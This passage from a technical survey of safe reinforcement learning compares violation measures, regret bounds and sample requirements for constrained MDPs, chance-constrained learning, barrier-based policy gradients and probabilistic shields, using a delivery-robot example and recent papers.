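where ζ is the largest permitted error of the closest model, n is the number of state variables, C_max is the largest cost of a step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The tightening has to be smaller than the safety margin of a policy that the designers already know to be safe. With n = 1, C_max = 1, σ = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, ζ must be below 0.0001 for ten steps and below 0.000001 for a hundred.

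The theorem may require an enormous number of models. M has to be at least

ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where B limits the error of the initial model and φ(ζ) grows as the required accuracy increases. If B²/2 + φ(ζ) = 7 and δ = 0.01, a robot with one state variable needs about 5,000 models, while one with four needs about 7 trillion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover these smaller numbers.

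In two simulated tasks, the algorithm stayed within the budget throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. The algorithm also kept a real remote-controlled race car within its limit on collisions, after initial training on recorded data. The car experiment used an ensemble of neural networks, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

A limit on the cost of a whole episode covers traps only if they cause harm before the episode ends. A robot sliding towards the pit at step H has not yet incurred any cost. Vignola and colleagues assume that each episode begins from a fresh start, which in practice may require someone to retrieve the robot.

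### Conditions for transfer

The guarantee of a safe bandit algorithm carries over to a whole trajectory if four conditions hold:

- The robot starts in a state from which it already knows how to stay safe. Without such a start, a learner can at best limit its total violation over many steps.
- At every step, the learner has a set of states that it believes to be safe, and in each of them it knows an action whose possible next states all remain in the set. As the learner collects data, it may add states to this set but never strand the robot outside it.
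- The noise is bounded, and the learner knows which next states it can produce.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence sets are right at all steps of all episodes together.

The proof works one step at a time. The robot starts inside the safe set. If the confidence sets are right, each action it takes leads to another state in the set, whatever the noise, so it stays safe at every step. The probability of any failure is therefore at most δ, regardless of H and K.

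If the noise is unbounded but the designer knows its distribution, the robot may still be able to keep the risk of the next step to at most some q after every safe history. The nested guarantee then holds with ξ = 1 − (1 − q)^H, so the bound on the total risk grows with both H and K.

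## What do regret and violation bounds for constrained MDPs guarantee?

Vignola and colleagues keep the expected cost of every episode within the budget, but their learner has to start from a policy already known to be safe. Much of the theory of constrained MDPs drops this requirement and lets the learner exceed the budget for a while. Its theorems bound both the regret and the constraint violation, which is the total excess over all K episodes. A typical bound on either grows like √K, so the average per episode tends to zero.

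"Violation" has at least four meanings in this literature, and two bounds that look the same can allow very different numbers of failures.

### Four measures of violation

Let J_k be the expected total cost of the policy that the learner uses in episode k, and let d be the limit.

- **Plain violation** is the sum of J_k − d over all episodes. An episode below the limit has a negative term, so cautious episodes offset bad ones.
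- **Positive violation** is the sum of max(J_k − d, 0). Cautious episodes count as zero and offset nothing.
- **Zero violation** means that J_k ≤ d in every episode.
- **Step-wise violation** is the sum of max(c(s_h, a_h) − τ, 0) over all steps of all episodes. Here c is the mean cost of the action taken in the state visited, and τ is a limit for each step.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, call positive violation "strong" violation and argue that some harms, such as severe errors in automated anaesthesia, don't average out. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, go further and object to any limit on an episode's expected cost, because a low cost at one step can offset a dangerous one at another.

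The first three measures use J_k, which averages over everything random in an episode, including the wind and the policy's random choices, so they don't include the cost that the robot actually incurs. Step-wise violation uses the states that the robot actually visits and averages only over the noise in each action's cost.

A theorem then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen measure stays below some bound over the whole learning run. For the first three measures, δ covers the chance that unrepresentative data lead the learner to choose a bad policy. For step-wise violation, it also covers the chance of unlucky transitions, because transitions determine which states the robot visits.

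Regret can hide bad episodes in the same way as plain violation. A policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best policy that stays within it, so its regret is negative and offsets reward lost in other episodes. Zuo, Wang and He therefore also sum only the positive regrets.

### Ten thousand episodes

Suppose an episode costs 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so J_k is the failure probability of the policy in episode k. If the limit is ξ = 0.01, a policy exactly at the limit would fail about 100 times in K = 10,000 episodes.

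A violation bound of order √K guarantees little over short runs. Suppose the bound is √K, ignoring constants, and the limit on the failure probability is ξ = 0.01 per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a plain or positive violation of 100 allows the failure probabilities to add up to Kξ + 100 = 200, twice the limit. Over a million episodes, the bound allows them to add up to 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, only 10% more than the limit.

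Now suppose the learner alternates between policies with failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0. Its plain violation is zero, because each episode at 0 offsets one at 0.02. Its positive violation is 5,000 · 0.01 = 50. Its expected number of failures is 100, the same as for a learner that stays at 0.01 throughout.

Plain violation is enough if only the total number of failures matters. Positive violation matters if each episode concerns a different person, because plain violation can be zero even when half of them face twice the permitted risk and the rest face none. Positive violation still doesn't show how the excess risk is spread across episodes. With a limit of 0.01, a positive violation of 100 could mean that all 10,000 episodes have a failure probability of 0.02, or that about 101 episodes are certain to fail and the rest are at the limit.

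Even zero violation allows 100 expected failures over 10,000 episodes, since every policy may have a failure probability of 0.01. If every policy fails at that rate, the chance of no failures at all is practically zero.

Suppose a failure is one step in a state of cost 1, and τ = 0, so a policy that satisfies the constraint never fails. Each failure then adds 1 to the step-wise violation, so a bound of 100 allows at most 100 actual failures.

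| Guarantee | Failures allowed in 10,000 episodes | Value for the alternating learner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain violation at most 100 | 200 expected | 0 |
| Positive violation at most 100 | 200 expected | 50 |
| Zero violation | 100 expected | Not satisfied |
| Step-wise violation at most 100 | 100 actual | About 100 |

### Optimism, pessimism and a price on cost

Most of these algorithms are optimistic about reward. They raise each action's estimated reward by a bonus that shrinks roughly like 1/√N after N visits, so rarely tried actions look attractive. The learner gains if such an action turns out to be good, and otherwise the extra visit shrinks its bonus.

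The learner can be optimistic or pessimistic about cost. Suppose the delivery robot faces the 100-step ledge, which has a 9.5% risk of a fall, and the limit is d = 0.05. The robot has fallen in 19 of 200 attempts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a 95% confidence interval for the risk of 0 to about 19.1%.

An optimistic learner uses the lower end. It takes the ledge on every trip, exceeds the limit by 0.045 each time and learns the true risk quickly. A pessimistic learner uses the upper end, which rules out taking the ledge every time. If it knows a safe policy, it can still mix the two. Let w be the upper bound on the cost of the policy it wants to try, and c₀ a known upper bound on the cost of the safe policy. It follows the safe policy with probability

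(w − d)/(w − c₀)

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most d. The detour has c₀ = 0, so the robot takes the ledge on 0.05/0.191, or about 26%, of its trips, and its real risk per trip is 2.5%. Before its first crossing, w = 1 and it takes the ledge on 5% of trips. After 20,000 crossings with the same share of falls, it takes the ledge on about 48%, close to the 53% that would be best if it knew the risk exactly.

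Exploration is much slower if the safe policy barely meets the limit. With c₀ = 0.045 and w = 1, the robot could try the ledge only about once in 190 trips.

A learner that mixes this way can have zero violation only because J_k averages over the choice of policy. On trips when the robot chooses the ledge, its risk is 9.5%, nearly twice the limit.

Another group of algorithms, called primal-dual methods, puts a price on cost. They use the multiplier λ from the penalty method for CMDPs and update it after each episode:

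λ ← max(0, λ + η · (estimated cost − d))

where η is the step size.

A price alone can make the learner alternate between the ledge and the detour. Suppose the ledge earns 0.19 more reward, so the two routes are equally attractive at a price of 2. The learner takes the ledge below that price and the detour above it. With η = 1 and exact costs, each ledge trip raises the price by 0.045 and each detour lowers it by 0.05, so the learner takes the ledge on about 53% of its trips. Over 10,000 episodes, its plain violation stays close to zero, but its positive violation reaches about 237.

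### The first bounds

Efroni and colleagues proved in 2020 that regret and violation can both grow like √K, and introduced the stricter measure that counts only positive violations. In 2021, Tao Liu and colleagues achieved zero violation by using a strictly safe policy known in advance. They also achieved constant plain violation with a primal-dual method that enforces a tighter limit than the real one. DOPE, which Bura and colleagues published in 2022, also had zero violation, and its regret grew more slowly with the number of states.

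In 2024, Müller and colleagues addressed the switching with a primal-dual method that converges to a good policy instead of oscillating around one. However, the bound on its positive violation grows like K^0.93, which is about 5,200 for 10,000 episodes, before constants. In the example above, each episode can contribute at most 0.99, or 9,900 in total, so the bound hardly constrains the learner.

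### Learning without a known safe policy

FlexDOME, the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues published in February 2026, almost eliminates the growth of positive violation. It adds two things to a primal-dual method. The first is a bonus for random choices combined with a penalty on large multipliers, which lets the policy settle on a mixture instead of switching back and forth. The second is a safety margin ε_k. In episode k, the learner aims for an expected cost of at most d − ε_k, and the margin shrinks like k^(−1/6).

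Earlier margins only had to cover the learner's total error across episodes. This is enough for plain violation, where a surplus in one episode offsets a shortfall in another. For positive violation, the margin has to cover the error in almost every individual episode. Zuo and colleagues find that the slowest of their error terms also shrink like k^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. They set the margin large enough to stay above all of these terms from some episode on, after which the violations stop.

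With probability at least 1 − δ, FlexDOME's positive violation is constant up to logarithmic factors, while its regret is of order K^(5/6). Much of this regret comes from the margin ε_k, because the learner gives up reward roughly in proportion to it, and the sum of k^(−1/6) over K episodes is about 1.2 K^(5/6). For 10,000 episodes, K^(5/6) is about 2,150, compared with 100 for √K.

FlexDOME assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit, but doesn't require that policy to be known. It uses the policy's slack to cap the multiplier.

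The constant can be very large because the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial phase. The length of this phase is of order (H³C)³, up to a logarithmic factor, where C depends on the numbers of states, actions, steps and constraints. With H = 5, even C = 1 gives about two million episodes, so a designer who plans to train for 10,000 episodes learns little from the theorem.

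In simulations with 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while two earlier methods oscillated and accumulated more violations. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too cautious, so the theorem doesn't cover these simulations. But the oscillations returned when they removed the stabilising terms, which supports the explanation of the switching.

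Some designers care less about the learning run than about the policy they get at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. They treat two cases, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ζ is the largest slack that any policy has:

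- Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may have an expected cost of up to d + ε. This takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes.
- Under strict feasibility, its expected cost must be at most d. This takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, these formulas give 40 million episodes for the relaxed setting and 4 billion for the strict one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for MDPs with no constraint, so if a small violation is allowed, the constraint adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed. The strict rate matches a lower bound that applies even to learners with a simulator.

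The permitted excess ε is an absolute amount. If the limit on failure probability is 1%, a policy with ε = 0.1 may fail in up to 11% of episodes. Lowering that maximum to 1.1% requires ε = 0.001, which takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

The strict guarantee applies to a mixture, which picks one of the K policies from training at random and follows it for a whole episode. The mixture's expected cost is the average of J₁, …, J_K, so it meets the limit exactly when the plain violation of the training run is zero or less. The alternating learner would therefore meet the limit by returning a mixture that is equally likely to follow a policy with a failure probability of 0.02 or one that never fails.

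During training, Liu and colleagues use optimistic cost estimates, so individual episodes can exceed the limit d. They therefore aim for a stricter limit, d − Δ, where Δ = ζε/(2H), or 0.005 in the numerical example. Over enough episodes, this small margin offsets the violations. The algorithm takes ζ as an input but not a safe policy, although Liu and colleagues mention building on the assumption of a safe policy when they discuss earlier work.

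The method also needs a lot of computation. Under relaxed feasibility, it updates the Lagrange multiplier and the policy on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ times before each episode, which is 100 million updates in the example. FlexDOME has an advantage here because its convergence theorem applies to the latest policy rather than a mixture. With settings chosen for an accuracy ε, that policy is nearly optimal and within the limit after on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

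### Starting from a known safe policy

As in a safe bandit problem, a learner that must respect the limit from the first episode needs a known safe policy to start from.

In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) assume that the learner knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and an upper bound on that cost. Rewards may change arbitrarily from episode to episode, as if an opponent chose them, but the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs stay fixed. For the delivery robot, the fee for a fast delivery might change every day while the ledge stays equally dangerous.

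Let m₀ be the margin by which the known policy's cost bound is below the limit, and m* the largest margin that any policy achieves. The existing algorithm for this problem, S-OPS, mixes its choices with the known policy by the formula given above. Its original regret bound was of order √K/m₀² for m₀ < 1. Zuo and Stradi's tighter analysis reduces this to √K/m₀, which is still large if the known policy barely meets the limit.

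Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore looks for a safer policy before it tries to earn reward:

1. It computes an optimistic estimate of m* and the policy that appears to achieve it.
2. It computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin.
3. If either the known policy or the new one has a guaranteed margin of at least half the optimistic estimate, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, it tries the new policy, mixed with the known one often enough to stay within the limit, and updates its estimates.

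After the search, it runs S-OPS from the safer policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode of both phases has an expected cost within the limit, and the regret is of order

√K/m* + 1/(m₀m*)

apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. With K = 1,000,000, m₀ = 0.01 and m* = 0.1, this is about 11,000. The new bound for S-OPS gives 100,000 and the original one 10 million.

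Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on these rates in general. The term 1/(m₀m*) comes from having to find a safer policy. In their construction, two actions earn high reward, but only one of them is safe, and the learner doesn't know which in advance. Until it finds out, it may take the two actions only with a total probability of order m₀/m*. Each trial provides information of order m*², so an episode provides about m₀m* on average, and the learner needs on the order of 1/(m₀m*) episodes to tell the actions apart.

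Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, examine how violation bounds depend on what the learner already knows. Their algorithms balance several rewards, such as speed and energy use, using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its expected costs, every policy it uses has zero violation with high probability. If it knows the policy but not its costs, it can still have zero violation by estimating them cautiously. If it knows neither, it must first find a safe policy, and the total violation is at most a constant.

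They also return a single policy instead of a mixture of whole policies. They average the occupancy measures of all the policies used in training and compute the policy whose occupancy measure is this average. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the new policy also meets the limit.

### Limits on single steps

Li and colleagues also allow "stepwise" constraints, but these limit the expected cost at a given step, averaged over all the states the robot might be in. If a robot has a 1% chance of being in a state of cost 1 at step 7, and the other possible states cost nothing, its expected cost at that step is 0.01.

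Xiong and colleagues define step-wise violation without this averaging over states. A policy is acceptable only if it reaches unsafe states with probability zero, so it has to avoid traps such as the icy slope. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, finds traps with the removal procedure, but it starts from the opposite assumptions to Shi and colleagues. It treats every state as safe until the lower end of the confidence interval for that state's cost exceeds τ, and it assumes that an action can lead only to the next states it has already seen.

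With probability at least 1 − δ, the step-wise violation is of order √(SHK) + S²AH². The S²AH² term accounts for transitions the learner has not seen before. These occur at most S²AH² times over the whole run, and each can cause violations in up to H steps. With S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10, this term is 4 million, which is 40 times the number of steps in 10,000 episodes.

Xiong and colleagues prove that, without prior knowledge of safety, any algorithm whose expected regret is at most HK/24 on every problem must have an expected violation of order at least √(SHK) on some problem.

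The SVAE algorithm in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) allows costs that depend on both the state and the action. A safe policy must exist, but it need not be known. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's step-wise violation is of order H√(SAK) + S²AH². If every action that exceeds the cost limit does so by at least some gap, the violation grows only as log K or a power of log K.

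Its regret bound is "instance-dependent", meaning it is smaller for easier problems. Besides a fixed term, the bound has two parts, one of which grows with the variance of the total reward under safe policies. The safety constraint can reduce this variance by removing risky routes. For example, if the constraint excludes the ledge and the detour always takes the same time, the robot has little left to learn about reward.

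The other part grows with the difficulty of recognising unsafe actions. An action whose mean cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 contributes 1/0.1² = 100 to this difficulty. Suppose another action is harmless in itself but leads, with probability 0.01, to a state whose only action exceeds the limit by 0.1. The earlier action contributes 100/0.01 = 10,000, because the learner must take it about 100 times to reach that state once. A lower bound shows that some dependence on both the variance and this difficulty is unavoidable.

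Learners of this kind discover a pit by falling into it. In the 12-cell grid with the icy slope, suppose there are five actions, H = 10, K = 10,000, δ = 0.05, τ = 0, and the pit has cost 1. SVAE keeps separate estimates for each action and each step of the episode, and it excludes an action in the pit only after trying it 50 times. It must therefore visit the pit 250 times at the same step number before it treats the pit as unsafe at that step. SUCBVI needs only about 30 visits in total, because it assumes that the cost depends only on the state and can therefore pool data across actions and steps. Either number of visits may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a single Mars rover.

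The meaning of a step-wise bound also depends on where the designer places the cost. If each step on the ledge has a cost equal to its probability of a fall, the "fallen" state has cost 0, and τ = 0.001, then the robot can take the ledge on every trip with zero step-wise violation, even though the risk accumulates. If the "fallen" state has cost 1 instead, the bound refers to an almost-sure constraint, which only the detour satisfies.

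### What holds with probability 1 − δ

The table lists the prior knowledge that each method from 2026 needs and what its theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ.

| Method | Known safe policy | Violations while learning | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexDOME | Not needed | Allowed | Total positive excess of expected cost is nearly constant |
| Returned mixture, strict feasibility | Not needed | Allowed | Expected cost of the returned mixture is at most d |
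| MA-OPS | Needed, with a bound on its cost | None | Expected cost is at most d in every episode |
| Multi-objective method of Li and colleagues | Needed, with its costs, in the main version | None | Expected cost is within the limit in every episode |
| SVAE | Not needed | Allowed | Excess of mean step costs, over the states visited, grows like √K |

Apart from SVAE, all of these are confidence statements about an expected cost. For MA-OPS, the statement is

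P(J_k ≤ d for every episode k) ≥ 1 − δ

Trajectories can exceed the budget often even when the confidence level 1 − δ is high. Suppose d = 1 and a learner uses policy C from the earlier comparison in all 10,000 episodes. Policy C has a cost of 1.9 on half of its trips and 0 on the rest, so the learner would have zero violation but go over budget in about 5,000 episodes.

The confidence error δ can also add to the expected number of failures. With a failure limit ξ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the earlier estimate K(δ + ξ) gives up to about 600 expected failures in 10,000 episodes, even with zero violation. Up to 500 of these come from the 5% of learning runs that the theorem doesn't cover.

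## Can chance constraints be learned with guarantees?

If the state includes a failure flag, the expected cost of an episode is the probability that it fails. Theorems about learning in CMDPs therefore apply to chance constraints, at least those that limit the probability of entering unsafe states.

### A CMDP learner with a failure flag

The following derivation is our own. A learner runs on the flagged states with budget d = ξ, so J_k is the probability that its policy fails in episode k. Suppose a theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the positive violation over K episodes is at most V. Then

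(J₁ + … + J_K)/K ≤ ξ + V/K

and the failure probability can exceed ξ + x in at most V/x episodes. With K = 10,000, ξ = 0.01 and V = 100, the average failure probability is at most 2%, and at most 1,000 episodes have a failure probability above 11%.

Freedman's inequality turns a bound on the sum of the failure probabilities into a bound on the number of failures. If the probabilities add up to at most 200, the run contains at most 235 failures with probability at least 95%.

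A learner that starts from a known safe policy, such as MA-OPS, can do better. With the flag, its zero-violation guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every policy it uses has a failure probability of at most ξ.

The flag changes the size of the problem in three ways:

- The number of states doubles. A violation bound proportional to √S then grows by 41%, and a term proportional to S² quadruples. The learner can avoid most of this by pooling its data, because the wind doesn't depend on whether the robot has failed before.
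- The total safety cost of an episode is at most 1, whereas an episode without the flag could contain H unsafe steps. A proof that uses the smaller range may remove a factor of up to H from the violation bound.
- The slack is at most ξ, because no policy can fail with a probability below zero.

The small slack can greatly increase the number of episodes needed. In the earlier example for the method of Liu, Li and Yang, strict feasibility took 4 billion episodes with a largest slack of 1. With twice the states and a slack of 0.01, the same formula gives 80 trillion, though the smaller cost range might reduce this.

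### A table of violation probabilities

For a limit on accumulated cost, the state must include the remaining budget instead of a flag. A learner that treats every combination of original state and budget as a separate state has far more states to explore. Lu and Yi avoid this by estimating transitions only for the original states and using the budget only in planning.

They study trajectories without a fixed end and discount costs by a factor γ per step. They stop the calculation after H steps, because later costs add almost nothing, and reserve a small part of the budget for those costs. They also use the budget grid described earlier, so the remaining budget b takes finitely many values.

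For a given policy, they define q(s, b, h) as the probability that the budget runs out by step H if the system is in state s at step h with budget b left. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards, each entry is an average of later entries:

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, h + 1)

The sum is over next states s′, a is the policy's action, and b′ is the budget left after that action. The entry for the starting state and full budget is the probability that the trajectory goes over budget.

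The learner doesn't know P. It draws n sample outcomes for each state-action pair from a simulator and forms a confidence set of transition probabilities that fit the samples. The set contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies is at most

κ = ((m − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(SA/δ))/n

where m is the largest number of possible next states. This divergence measures how poorly a candidate distribution explains the observed frequencies. The set can include outcomes that never appeared in the samples, which matters when falls are rare.

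The algorithm then replaces the average in the table with the worst case:

q̄(s, b, h) = max over p in the confidence set of Σ p(s′) · q̄(s′, b′, h + 1)

In the worst case on the 100-step ledge, the risk at each step is the highest value in its confidence set. Suppose there are 400 state-action pairs, δ = 0.05, and the robot falls in 0.1% of the samples at every position.

| Samples per pair | Highest step risk in the set | Upper bound for the trajectory | True risk |
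|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.43% | 34.8% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.18% | 16.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 11.6% | 9.5% |

Lu and Yi prove that, if the confidence sets are correct, the bound exceeds the true value for the rounded budget by at most 2√(Hκ/2), which grows only with the square root of the horizon H. This holds because divergences add up over the steps, and two trajectory probabilities differ by at most the square root of half the total divergence.

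### Why the number of policies doesn't matter

The learner chooses its policy after seeing the data, so a guarantee for one policy fixed in advance isn't enough. The chosen policy may look safe only because of chance variation in the samples.

An earlier method, from Yi, Lu and Wu's *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, estimates the transition probabilities, simulates every deterministic policy in the estimated model, and discards those that go over budget too often. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies to simulate, even if their choice of action doesn't depend on the budget.

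A union bound over N policies increases the required number of samples by ln N times a factor that depends on the accuracy. For the 4¹⁰⁰ policies, ln N is about 139. N is far larger for policies that also use the budget and the step number. With γ = 0.99, d = 1 and the grid in Lu and Yi's theorem, there are about 12,800 budget levels and 1,407 steps. The policy table for 100 states then has 1.8 billion entries, and ln N is about 2.5 billion.

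Lu and Yi need a union bound only over the 400 state-action pairs, which contributes ln(400/0.05), or about 9. Suppose all 400 confidence sets contain the true probabilities. The worst-case table equals the true one at the last step. If it is at least as high as the true one at step h + 1, it is also at least as high at step h, because the true probabilities are among the candidates. It is therefore at least as high at every step, for every policy at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. As in Safe-LUCB, the whole guarantee rests on a single event with probability at least 1 − δ.

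### How many samples does this take?

The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose worst-case violation probability is below ξ by three quarters of a chosen margin ρ. If there are none, it returns "UNRESOLVED". Up to logarithms, Lu and Yi show that it needs a total number of samples of order

SA · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy then goes over budget with probability at most ξ, and its reward is within ε of the reward of the best policy that passes the rounded test with margin ρ. Any planner error adds to ε.

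The first term is for learning the reward, and the second is for showing that the policy is safe. With S = 100, A = 4, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.005, each term contributes 1.6 billion samples, for a total of 3.2 billion. Lu and Yi translate the earlier method's requirement into S²A(1 − γ)⁻⁴(ε⁻² + ρ⁻²), which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ here, or 50 million times that total. These figures ignore constants.

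Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound. Any learner that uses a simulator and returns a safe, near-optimal deterministic policy with probability at least 2/3 needs samples on that order for some problem. The reward term is the same as in an MDP without constraints, so a chance constraint doesn't make the reward harder to learn. The safety term can still dominate, because ρ can't exceed ξ. For a limit of one failure in a million, it is at least 4 × 10¹⁶ in the example.

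The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The simulator can supply outcomes for any state and action, including dangerous ones.
- Each action has at most m possible next states, and m is known and doesn't grow with the problem. Gaussian noise on open ground doesn't satisfy this.
- A planner can find the best policy that passes the worst-case test. Lu and Yi show that exact planning of this kind is NP-hard, so the theorem counts samples but not computing time.
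- Some policy passes the rounded test with margin ρ.

The last assumption can fail even for a safe policy. In the example with γ = 0.99, rounding and the reserve for late costs can add as much as 0.11 to a trajectory's cost. If every trajectory under a policy has a cost of 0.95, the policy never exceeds a budget of 1, but it may fail the rounded test on every trajectory.

In a simulated power network, Lu and Yi used the algorithm to control a battery while limiting the chance of excessive line overloads to 15%. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best deterministic policy in all 60. They compared it with a learner that enforced the limit through Markov's inequality, by capping the expected cost at ξd. That learner returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Its best possible reward was only 0.2% lower than the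 algorithm's, so the algorithm's main advantage in this example was needing less data.

### What is established without a simulator?

An online learner can sample a state only after reaching it, and the way there may be dangerous. Lu and Yi's theorem about the table therefore doesn't cover online learning.

For unsafe states in a finite MDP, the flag-based guarantees above do cover it.

The same approach works for accumulated costs on a budget grid, but the bounds get worse. With 2,000 budget levels, a bound proportional to √S grows by a factor of about 45, and one proportional to S² by a factor of 4 million. An online learner could pool its data across budget levels, since the budget doesn't affect the wind. This should remove much of the need for extra data, but neither the simulator theorem nor the general CMDP bounds establish how much.

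### Staying safe from one update to the next

A table of transitions is impractical for a humanoid robot with dozens of continuous measurements. Policy-gradient methods instead describe the policy by a list of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. They run the current policy, estimate which parameter changes would increase the reward, and adjust the parameters slightly in that direction.

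Ni and Kamgarpour apply this approach to their flagged problem, where the robot must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. They maximise

reward + η · ln(success probability − (1 − ξ))

for a small η > 0. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit, so it acts as a barrier. With η = 0.01, the weight on the safety gradient is 1 when the slack is 0.01, and 100 when the slack is 0.0001.

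The algorithm starts from a safe policy. At each update, it runs a batch of trajectories, computes a lower confidence bound on the slack, and chooses a step small enough to stay within the limit. If each update has error probability β, all the policies from I updates are safe with probability at least 1 − Iβ.

This confidence falls linearly with the number of updates, but a learner can restore it with larger batches, because the required batch size grows only like ln(1/β). To keep the total error at 5% over 10,000 updates, the learner needs β = 0.000005 and batches about four times as large as for a single update.

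Ni and Kamgarpour's learner still needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories to come within order ε of the best reward, ignoring constants, logarithms and an error that depends on the policy class. The theorem also requires η to be no larger than the known slack of some policy, so η can't exceed ξ. With ξ = ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10¹² trajectories. If every policy failed at the permitted rate of 1%, 10 billion trajectories would fail without the learner ever breaking the chance constraint.

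The theorem also assumes that the policy keeps exploring enough and that, near the limit, some change in its parameters would make it safer. Ni and Kamgarpour leave extensive simulations to future work.

### Humanoid and aerial robots

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres and colleagues put the safety condition directly into each update. Let v be the policy's failure probability minus ξ, so v is negative when the policy is safe. The algorithm chooses the change u closest to the direction that most improves the task, subject to

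αv + (gradient of v) · u + (β/2)‖u‖² ≤ 0

where α and β are positive constants. With exact gradients and a small enough step size h, the next policy has a value of v of at most (1 − αh) times the current one. If αh = 0.1 and the slack is 0.004, an update can reduce the slack to 0.0036 but no further. A policy that starts out unsafe becomes safer by at least the same proportion at each update.

The robot has to estimate v and its gradient from trajectories. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the condition above has a solution at every update, a policy that starts safe exceeds the limit by at most an error term. This holds over I updates with probability at least 1 − Iδ̄, where δ̄ is the probability of an estimation error in one update. With δ̄ = 0.0001, the guaranteed probability is 95% after 500 updates and zero after 10,000. The error term includes the bias of the estimates, which doesn't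 shrink with more trajectories. A designer can lower the limit to compensate, but only if the error term is smaller than ξ.

They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid that learned to walk, squat and crawl. Each simulated episode lasted ten seconds, or 500 policy steps. While walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, limit its tilt, and keep its centre of pressure within the area under its feet. They compared the method with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm without a safety constraint. When walking, the robot violated the constraints substantially less often with the new method than with PPO, and eventually earned a comparable reward. On the squatting task, PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as the new method, but only with the right penalty weight.

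A small Crazyflie drone had to reach changing targets among moving obstacles. In simulation, it kept a low violation rate throughout training and earned a reward similar to PPO's. Mestres and colleagues then transferred the policies to the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles.

These tests don't confirm the theorem, because several of its assumptions failed:

- The batches were smaller than the theorem requires. For a network with 100,000 parameters, an error of 0.001, δ̄ = 0.0001 and gradient estimates of at most 1 per parameter, it requires about 4 trillion trajectories per update.
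- The step sizes did not satisfy the theorem's condition.
- The gradient estimates were biased, and Mestres and colleagues have no tight bound on the bias.
- The height limit for crawling changed during training, from 0.3 m to 0.2 m.

The robots also trained on a discounted count of unsafe steps instead of the chance constraint. Over 500 steps, a nominal limit of 1% guarantees a failure probability of at most 1.3% with γ = 0.999, but only at most about 30% with γ = 0.99.

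### Shields that ration the risk

If the designers already know how the robot can get into danger, the learner doesn't have to discover the risk by experience. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield, a program that restricts the learner's available actions so that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state stays at or below ξ.

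The program first computes, for each state s, an upper bound B(s) on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there. It then adds a safety level q to the state, which is the failure probability the agent may still use up. The level starts at ξ. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a level for every possible next state, under two conditions:

- The average of the next levels, weighted by their probabilities, is at most q.
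- The level of each next state s′ is at least B(s′).

For example, suppose q = 0.05 and an action leads to a safe area with probability 0.9 and to an icy path with probability 0.1. If the lowest possible risk on the ice is 0.2, the agent must reserve 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02 for it. The remaining 0.03 allows a risk of up to 0.03 / 0.9 ≈ 0.033 in the safe area. If the lowest possible risk on the ice is instead 0.6, the action needs at least 0.06, so the agent can't take it with probability 1. It may still take it with a smaller probability, if it takes a safer action often enough to keep the average risk within 0.05.

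The safety level works like a barrier function with c = 0, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting level, ξ. Like risk allocation, the shield divides a total risk among steps, but its division can depend on what happens along the trajectory.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then optimize for reward within the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield contains near-optimal safe policies if the bounds B(s) are accurate enough.

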